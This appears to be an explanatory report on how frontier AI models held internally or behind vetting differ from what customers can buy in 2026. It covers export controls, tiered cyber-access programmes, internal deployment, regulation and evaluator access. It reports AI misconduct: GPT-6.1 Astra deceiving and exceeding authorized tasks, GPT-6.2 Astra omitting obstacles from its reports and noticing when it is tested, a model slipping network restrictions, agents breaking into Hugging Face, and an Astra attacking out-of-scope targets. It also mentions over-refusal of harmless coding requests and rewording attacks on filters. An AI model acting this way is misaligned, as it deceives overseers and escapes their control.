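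The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. General users had been without it for 19 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives 18 days because it counts only to the lifting of the controls. On 1 July, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners abroad and to some in the United States.

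During the suspension, nobody could buy the product that Fable 5's published scores described. After the suspension, the product had a different classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Mercor's tests showed that the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

The government also influenced OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6. OpenAI first gave the model only to partners that the government had approved, and Wingrove and Metz report that the administration requested this restriction. The release date therefore no longer depends only on when a laboratory is ready.

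### Anthropic's verification programmes

Until August 2026, organisations could use Mythos 5 only by joining Glasswing. On 21 August Anthropic added the model to Claude Security, its code-scanning product, giving all enterprise customers access to it through that product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of faults with suggested repairs but cannot send the model prompts. The company considers this much safer than direct access, because an attacker has little opportunity to steer the model. Without direct access, customers can test how well the product finds faults in their own code, but cannot run other benchmarks on the model.

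In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had offered a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. The combined programme has three tiers and includes Mythos models from version 5.1 onwards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results of Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5 under different tiers' safeguards. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each of ten challenges in CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation.

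| Access | Who can apply | Main additional work allowed | Approved users | Target time for a decision | Opus 5.5's successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Not needed | None | No limit | None | 0 |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks | 34 |
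| Specialized Access | Organisations | Break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None | Not reported |

Without approval, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 attempts (68%) succeeded. The 68-point gap between no approval and Red Team Access, with the same model, is one of the largest that access alone has produced in a published test. The 68% is a rough estimate because there were only ten different challenges, but chance cannot explain the difference between 0 and 34 successes.

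Anthropic's benchmark table for Mythos 5.2 lists Opus 5.5 at 67.6% on CyScenarioBench "without safeguards". This is almost the same as the 68% under Red Team Access, so approved testers can apparently get the full published performance. Customers without approval can expect no success on such tasks, although they can buy a model of the same name. The low result under Defense Access is partly intended, because the benchmark measures attacks and this tier is for defence.

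Individuals who want Defense Access need a paid plan and government-issued photo identification, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must confirm that they meet security standards, such as replacing their API keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ two testers with certificates in offensive security. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access, but existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used.

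Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to serve clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products in which clients can prompt the model themselves. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to watch for misuse. This can exclude organisations that require zero data retention, although eligible customers with an existing zero-retention contract may keep it.

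Life scientists can apply through a separate programme. According to The Decoder, Anthropic planned in June to let selected researchers use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards. Safeguards can therefore depend on the customer's field as well as the model.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 appeared together in November, at the same price. General users no longer have to wait for a Mythos-class model for most tasks, but they still cannot use its full abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Access for approved customers has continued to widen. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that verified US public-sector security teams could now use Mythos 5.2 on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work. Approved customers there can also use it on data covered by US arms-export rules.

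### App first, API later

OpenAI has sometimes given subscribers access to a coding model before independent developers got it. It released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 to paying ChatGPT users, who could run it in the Codex app, on the command line, in code editors and on the web. OpenAI planned to add API access later, according to eWeek's *GPT-5.3-Codex*.

OpenAI delayed API access to GPT-5.3-Codex because of security concerns. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the launch as the first that the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not want to immediately let users automate the model on a large scale through an API. OpenAI also started a pilot programme for trusted cybersecurity users and promised $10 million in API credits for security research.

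GitHub began adding OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to its coding assistant, Copilot, four days after the launch (GitHub, 2026), before most developers had access to the model. Developers could use it through Microsoft's Foundry service by late February, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry*.

In the first days, outsiders could run GPT-5.3-Codex only in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Copilot soon offered a second harness, but testers could not yet run the model in one they controlled. If the model scored lower than published, they could check their effort setting and repeat the test, but they could not find out how much of the result depended on the Codex harness.

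Technical limits can cause similar delays. OpenAI first released Codex-Spark, a version of Codex that responds very quickly on specialised hardware, to ChatGPT Pro subscribers and a small group of API partners. It said that usage limits might change with demand and that it wanted to tune the integration before expanding access.

Even when a model reaches the app and the API at the same time, the two versions may differ. OpenAI noted in September that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differed slightly from the one in its API, Codex and ChatGPT Work. Someone who tries a few benchmark questions in the chat window may therefore be testing a different version from the one that produced the scores published at launch.

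### GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API developers "over the coming days", without putting its app ahead of the API. Enterprise administrators had to switch it on for their staff.

Some of Astra's cybersecurity functions took longer to release. OpenAI reported on its launch page that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the company had run the test without production safeguards. It said on the same page that the released version would review and repair code but refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates an attack. ExploitBench requires working exploits, so an ordinary customer should probably expect a score near zero. The launch table has no result with the safeguards on.

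Approved defenders can get looser safeguards through OpenAI's Daybreak programme. The programme has had two tiers since 7 August, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for most defensive work. Daybreak Red is for more advanced work, including authorised penetration testing.

On 5 November OpenAI gave selected Daybreak Red customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that all approved customers in that tier were to get it over the following weeks. They could use the older GPT-5.6 Cyber immediately.

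Approval changes more at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 differs from Fable 5.2 only in its safeguards, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is a separate model from Astra. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If an approved customer gets a better result with GPT-6 Cyber than with Astra, both the model itself and its safeguards may have contributed.

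Google also restricted access at first when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, Business Today (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

The length of the wait has varied from none to two months in the cases with known dates.

| Model (all 2026) | First outside users | Wider access | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Paying ChatGPT users, 5 February | Developers on Microsoft Foundry, late February | About two and a half weeks |
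| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, 7 April | General users, who got its successor Fable 5 on 9 June | 63 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, 3 September | Paying ChatGPT users and API developers | Days, as planned at launch |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers, 5 November | All approved Daybreak Red customers | Weeks, as planned at launch |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations, November | General users, as Fable 5.2 with stricter safeguards | None |

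### Arguments for and against vetted access

Anthropic's main argument for vetted access is that it gives defenders time to search their software with a new model before attackers have anything similar, so they can repair many faults before anyone exploits them. In June, the company expected that many other developers would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. By that estimate, defenders would have until some time between December 2026 and June 2027.

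Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Help Net Security reports that more than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities are rated high or critical. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, which the firm says would previously have taken a larger team several months.

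Finding a fault protects people only once someone repairs it, though, and unwire.hk points out that Anthropic has not published what share of the faults has been repaired. Anthropic expects checking reported faults to become a bottleneck and advises security managers to set aside more staff for it. If repairs take longer than the head start, attackers could find the remaining faults themselves before anyone fixes them.

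OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows why even a short head start could matter. CNA reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The search cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. Attackers with a comparable model could presumably search just as cheaply and would need only one unpatched vulnerability.

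One objection is that vetted access favours large firms. Glasswing's launch partners included several of the world's largest technology companies and a major US bank. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could have given them an advantage over smaller competitors. Banks, regulators and governments outside the United States asked for access or for the findings, and European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to negotiate, Bug.hr reports.

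Anthropic can reply that access should depend on how many people a repair protects. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners would affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to begin with large companies, but a weaker reason to keep smaller defenders waiting once the programme works. Anthropic has since partly addressed the objection by opening Defense Access to individuals, but independent researchers still cannot apply for Red Team Access, however experienced they are.

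Some security researchers have a related complaint about OpenAI. They told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. If those models are far behind Astra, a restricted Astra may still be the better tool, but if they are nearly as good, the restrictions mostly slow down people who follow the rules.

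The other main objection is that rivals and critics cannot check the laboratories' claims. Stanford's Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained about missing details in Astra's system card. Their complaint applies even more strongly to a model like GPT-6 Cyber, because most outsiders cannot test it themselves. Anthropic's table, for example, lists CyScenarioBench scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, but these do not show which model is better because, as Anthropic notes, each laboratory's score is based on different tasks.

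Approved customers can provide some outside evidence. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, reported that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches for vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Help Net Security. Mozilla knows its own code and can confirm each fault, so its report is more informative than a score from a test only the laboratory has seen. But Mozilla has also worked closely with Anthropic all year, and a firm without that experience might not get the same improvement.

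## Models used only inside the laboratory

Mozilla could confirm the faults that Mythos 5.2 found because it had access to the model. Customers cannot confirm the findings of a model that only the laboratory's staff use. If the laboratory publishes a score for such a model, customers can compare that score only with the scores of the older or smaller models they can buy.

Internal deployment is a laboratory's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that laboratories often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. A laboratory may also let an internal model change experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Even a customer who bought access to the same checkpoint would therefore have stricter safeguards and a more limited harness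 than the laboratory does.

### Why a laboratory may not sell its best model

The simplest reason a laboratory can have a stronger model than its customers do is that preparing a model for sale takes time. A laboratory first trains a model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. It then trains the model further to follow instructions and use tools, and tests it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4.

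Laboratories also have limited computing capacity, and chips serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, ten of whom gave this as a reason to keep a model internal. One suggested that $100,000 of computation might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, selling that computation to customers would be the better use only at a price more than ten times its cost. This is one person's guess, though, and saved salaries do not bring in money to pay for chips.

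A laboratory can avoid the cost of serving a large model by distilling it into a smaller one and selling that instead. Customers then get much of the large model's skill at a lower price. One interviewee expected laboratories to do this partly because rivals could distil a large model if it were on sale.

The most common reason for internal use, mentioned by twelve interviewees, was the wish to stay ahead of competitors. But a laboratory can make a model harder to copy without withholding it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a model's private reasoning is especially valuable for training a copy because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. In an automated test, attackers recovered this reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on average from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% from GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. Rivals can still train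 on the visible answers, so better safeguards only partly remove the competitive reason for keeping a model internal.

The need for money is the main pressure on laboratories to release models instead of keeping them internal. Ten interviewees mentioned laboratories' dependence on investors and revenue as a reason to release research-capable models. One of them, a startup founder, said that laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see growing sales.

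### How long models have stayed internal

Public information gives an interval for three well-known models, but each interval measures something different.

| Model | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finishes pretraining | Public release | About 7 months |
| o1 | Earliest known date for "Q*", the project behind it, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
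| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version, 24 February 2026 | Announcement with test results, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |

The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck's post *How useful is the information you get* on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. GPT-4's seven months include the six months of safety work and improvements, so OpenAI spent most of that time preparing the model rather than holding back a finished product.

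The start of the o1 interval is less certain. Q* existed by November 2023, but it may have been an early version of the method rather than a model OpenAI could have sold, so the ten months may include much of o1's development. They could also be too short, because work on Q* may have begun earlier.

The interval for Mythos Preview begins when Anthropic's staff were already using the model and ends with an announcement rather than a public release. The model never went on general sale, so its interval from internal use to general availability has no end date.

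The three periods average about six months, but that figure mixes development time, secrecy and the wait for an announcement. A meaningful average would measure the time between the same two events for every model, such as first internal use and general availability. It would also include models that laboratories have never mentioned, some of which may have stayed internal for much longer.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

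OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, it said it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

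Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe. The model had improved in that it was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult, but OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

The same trade-off could help a model like this score well on a benchmark. An agent that keeps going without asking for permission may finish more tasks, and a grader that checks only the final result will miss a false report of how the agent got there. A high score for GPT-6.1 Astra would therefore have been consistent with OpenAI's decision.

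News reports at first differed on whether OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was final. Mint's headline called it a pause, while *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) called it a cancellation. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the earlier version as scrapped. OpenAI had planned to release that version in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than intended for a new Astra.

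GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6.1 Astra in OpenAI's range. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected the 6.1 checkpoint or built 6.2 from a different one, and how much 6.2 improves on the problems that led OpenAI to shelve 6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra on general sale. According to passages Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the faults OpenAI had found in 6.1.

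Outside results suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra is more careful about permission. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the model scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the benchmark GDPx, about four times the previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked before acting. According to Zvi, the media company Every found that the model stopped too soon when building complete programs. Both would make sense if OpenAI had traded some persistence for caution, but Every's finding is one team's impression.

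Passing an alignment test is also weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Zvi argues that equal scores may therefore hide a decline in alignment. This does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse in real use, but the internal tests alone cannot show that OpenAI solved the problem.

### Mathematics from an unreleased model

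In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. TNW reported that many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and that OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors. Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it.

In Lean, an author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines an even number as twice some whole number. If the two numbers are 2m and 2n, their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number. The kernel checks that this equation follows from the rules of arithmetic and accepts the proof.

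A person must still check that the code states the right theorem. If the author mistakenly defined "even" as "divisible by one", Lean's kernel would accept a proof that every number is even. The person must also check that the author has not left a step unproved or added a convenient axiom, and Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on. If a manuscript has no Lean proof, mathematicians have to read the argument itself, which can take months for a difficult result.

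Correct proofs show that the model can solve some hard problems, but not how often it succeeds. Correct manuscripts on 722 different problems would mean a success rate of 72% if OpenAI had tried the model on 1,000 problems, but 0.7% if it had tried 100,000. The manuscripts also cannot show how much computation the model used or how much help it had from people.

Outsiders could estimate the gap between this model and a public one by giving the public model the same problems. If it solved them, customers would not need the unreleased model for that work. If it failed, the cause might be a weaker checkpoint, less computation or a worse harness. The test works only if the public model did not see the manuscripts in training and cannot find them on the web, so it becomes harder to run as companies release newer models.

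### What researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether laboratories would release models that could contribute meaningfully to frontier AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, 10 expected laboratories to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave more qualified answers, for instance that it would depend on the company. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of all 25 interviewees expecting systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments. This claim is broader, because laboratories could reserve more of these systems and still sell some.

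These figures are a poor guide to what researchers in general expect. The interviewers invited 182 people and only 25 agreed, several of them recruited through personal contacts. The team also used an AI model, Claude, to sort the transcripts into categories for the published counts.

OpenAI's 2026 release of GPT-6.2 Astra went against what half of those 20 researchers had expected. Anyone can pay to use the model, and it is the first publicly released model that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement, one level below "Critical". Anthropic sells Fable 5 but limits the model's help with developing advanced AI. A laboratory can therefore release a model and still reserve for its own staff the ability that matters most to its rivals.

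### The dispute over delayed release

The argument for delaying a release is that a laboratory loses much of its control over a model once it is on sale. Criminals can misuse the model, and rivals can transfer its skills to one without safeguards. A delay gives the laboratory more time to test the model and improve its safeguards. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now requires "safety cases", which call for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. The company accepts slower releases in return for more confidence that it can proceed safely.

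AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only the public release can make the most serious risks worse. A laboratory might use a model internally for AI research and have it build a more capable successor. If the first model has goals that its makers did not intend, or serves only a few people, its successor may too. A safety test before public release then comes too late, because the successor already exists. A long delay also means that the public and most researchers know only weaker models, while a few people control the strongest one.

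The post therefore recommends delaying public release only if the laboratory also slows down development and internal use. It says that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but that the effect over one to five years is unclear, because defenders also need access and society learns about risks from using the models. It also suggests that biological risks may justify more restriction than cyber risks, since a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders as much. It describes faster AI research by competitors as perhaps the biggest drawback of public release, and tentatively concludes that the benefits are larger.

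The two sides disagree mainly about whether public use or internal use of a model is more dangerous. If people still direct the research and check its results, an internal model has less chance to shape its successor, and preventing misuse is a good reason to delay public release. But if models do most of the research themselves, internal use is more dangerous, and delaying release to customers does nothing to limit it.

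OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra kept the model from customers but did not in itself prevent internal use. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests that the bar for internal use may be lower. Yet a model that exceeds its authority could do more damage inside OpenAI, where staff can give it access to the company's code, messages and infrastructure, than in a customer's chat window.

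OpenAI also took a step of the kind AI Futures Notes recommends. On 20 September a different model got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The company then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. IT之家 reports that the halt to training lasted 11 days. The halt affected the laboratory's own work as well as future customers, though it was short compared with the months a release can take.

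### Competition and the length of the gap

Buck thinks laboratories now release models fairly soon after training and testing because competitors would otherwise overtake them. He estimates that joining a leading laboratory would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This guess covers all information relevant to AI safety, so it does not measure how long models stay internal. He thinks knowing a laboratory's safety practices is more important than knowing about its models early.

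The known cases from 2026 partly support him. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's results after six weeks of internal use and offered the public a model of the same class after 15 weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after announcing that it had shelved 6.1. These waits are shorter than those for GPT-4 (seven months) and o1 (ten months), although the intervals are not strictly comparable.

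Competition may bring models to the public sooner, but safety concerns and government orders can still delay them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its ability to attack software. The US government also took Fable 5 off the market for reasons unrelated to competition.

Buck expects the gap to grow if one company's models speed up its own research so much that it no longer fears its rivals. Public results do not show such a lead. According to Zvi, Epoch AI's index of model capabilities puts Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra almost level. However, a company with a large internal lead could hide it by releasing models only slightly better than its competitors' products, so similar public results are weak evidence that the companies' internal models are also similar.

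The same delay also matters more when progress is faster. If models improve twice as quickly, customers three months behind miss twice as much improvement.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has a similar requirement. The EU has the AI Act and a Code of Practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Kwon and Casper compared these laws as they stood in January 2026.

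| Requirement | EU rules | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When internal use counts | When a company puts a system into service for its own use, unless the system's sole purpose is scientific research | The law covers internal use but does not define how "extensively" a company must use a model | As in California, but only within New York |
| Routine reports on internal models | A general safety framework | Quarterly risk summaries | Quarterly risk summaries |
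| Reports of serious incidents | At any stage of a model's life | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

Customers learn little about internal models from the reports the law requires. The EU requires a detailed report on a model when the company puts it on the market, and SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model. A laboratory that uses a model only internally does not have to publish the SB 53 report, and customers cannot learn from a confidential risk summary how far the products on sale lag behind that model.

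Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules. The first is unclear scope. A company might classify a model as exempt research even though its staff use it every day to write code. In California and New York, the company could argue that its staff do not use the model "extensively", since neither state's law defines the word.

The second gap is that the rules assume a fairly stable product. A laboratory can retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems at any time, without the version numbers and launch dates that customers expect. A quarterly summary may therefore be out of date within weeks. The EU requires a new assessment after a "material" change in capabilities, but lets the developer decide what counts as material.

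The third gap is that regulators depend on the companies for information. Customers and journalists can report problems with a public product, but not with a model they have never heard of. New York will require developers to register, so the state will know which companies to ask but not which internal models they have. California has no register, but protects certain employees who report dangers. Neither state has an independent way to verify the summaries. A proposed US federal law would let regulators demand code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate.

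A court case can reveal more. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over incidents that included a break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Hugging Face, as a victim outside OpenAI, could report the break-in. If a model misbehaves only on its developer's own systems, regulators will usually hear of it only from the developer or an employee who comes forward.

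## What outside testers can check

Anyone with an API key can test a model that is on sale, but only in the form the laboratory sells. Laboratories also give some benchmark organisations and safety evaluators early access, sometimes to versions customers never get. These testers can check things customers cannot, but they often have only days to do it.

### Three kinds of tester

| | Public with an API key | Benchmark organisations with early access | Government institutes and independent evaluators |
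|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The released one | One the laboratory expects to release | Often one or more early ones |
| Safeguards | Those of the product | Usually those of the product | Sometimes reduced or switched off |
| Internal information | Only what the laboratory publishes | Little | Sometimes private reasoning and statements about internal tests |
| Time | As long as the model stays on sale | Short | Usually between a few days and three weeks |
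| Who decides on publication | The tester | The organisation, under its own rules | The laboratory and the evaluator, under their agreement |

Benchmark organisations can run a model in their own harness, so their scores don't have to depend on the laboratory's software. But they may lack the time for a full test. ARC Prize ran Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because its testing window was short, so the model's official score of 30.2% may understate what a customer could get at max effort.

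Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, test mainly for dangerous abilities. They learn more from a model without safeguards than from the product, because a refusal can hide what the model can do. In September 2026 the UK institute reported on tests of a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to TNW, the model sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. Ordinary customers cannot repeat this test because OpenAI does not sell them Astra without the classifiers.

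Evaluators also depend on what the laboratory tells them. Charnock and colleagues report one case in which OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but METR could not check it without seeing those results.

### How long evaluators have before release

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access times that laboratories and evaluators have published. miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked it, so it may contain errors. For example, it credits "Stein et al." with a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appears in the paper by Charnock and colleagues. Most entries quote a system card or an evaluator's own report.

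| Model | Evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days in the system card, three weeks in METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, beginning four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo | Less than a week |
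| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days. The list leaves out the many models with no published testing time, so it may not be typical of the industry.

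The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Of the tests in the table, only METR's test of GPT-5 came close. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August. It tested for three weeks, and it is unclear whether it kept access until the release. The UK institute had Opus 4.6 for three days, 15% of that minimum. OpenAI's outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o over about two and a half months before its launch in 2024, but OpenAI did not state how long any one tester had access.

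Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given only one to three weeks can usually find only obvious problems. That is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones, build a suitable harness or repeat failed runs. Apollo decided against a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Hurried tests can also make an agent look weaker than it is, since a poor harness can lower a model's score by many points.

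A laboratory may keep training the model during a test as long as 20 days, so the evaluators may test a different checkpoint from the one it releases. Repeating the main tests on the final version would solve this, if the laboratory allows time for it.

### ARC Prize's hidden tasks and Anthropic's retention rule

In June 2026 a data-retention rule kept ARC Prize from testing a model that any developer could buy. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send its hidden tasks to the provider's servers, where they could end up in training data. Its *Official Testing Policy* therefore requires zero data retention from every provider. ARC Prize still calls the tasks "semi-private" because it cannot rule out leaks over time.

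Anthropic released Fable 5 with a requirement that it keep all prompts and answers for at least 30 days on every platform where the model was available. Customers whose contracts promised zero retention had to turn on retention before they could use the model.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a sophisticated attacker can spread an attack over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then deleting it would miss the pattern. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* cites an example from Anthropic's help pages, in which an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through.

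ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over the questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize promised to publish results if it could test the model without sharing them. Some other evaluators withheld their own unpublished prompts for the same reason.

iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic had promised not to train on the retained data and to delete it after 30 days. If the company kept these promises, the tasks would never have reached a training set. However, it could keep flagged content for up to two years, and approved reviewers could read it. Anthropic records all human access in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

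ARC Prize also had a good reason not to make an exception. It tests every model on the same 55 hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, so one leak could cast doubt on all of a laboratory's later scores. Other providers would have had reason to ask for the same exception.

The conflict has since ended in practice, at least for now. The 30-day rule still applied when Fable 5 returned to the market on 1 July (Lutkus, 2026, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance*). Two months later, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until a new monitoring system was ready. By 22 November, ARC Prize's *Results* included scores for three Fable models.

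| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | No score |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.5% | 90.0% | No score |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

These scores probably come from the hidden tasks, because the figures for Opus 5 in the same list match its verified scores. ARC Prize does not explain in the list when or on what terms it tested the Fable models. Anthropic's temporary offer is the most likely explanation for the first two. The two missing ARC-AGI-3 scores may be unrelated to retention, since the list has none for Opus 5.5 either. Cost or lack of time could be the reason.

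The same problem could return, because AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers the temporary zero-retention terms for Fable 5 and 5.1 only until 31 December 2026, and only for internal use. Under Anthropic's new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores the data for 30 days in a cloud account it controls, and Anthropic's software scans the data for misuse. Anthropic's staff do not have to review it.

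ARC Prize should have no problem with storage in its own account, since it already has copies of its tasks. It might object to the scanning, because the software must be able to read the tasks. OpenAI has announced a similar system, and as of early September neither company had explained how its software would read data that its staff supposedly cannot see. ARC Prize will have to decide whether such an arrangement still counts as zero retention.

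### When benchmark organisations publish

ARC Prize publishes its results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's public release. If a model is already on sale, the 30 days begin when the test ends. Sponsors cannot ask for a delay, so a laboratory that agrees to a test cannot hide a poor score for a product it sells.

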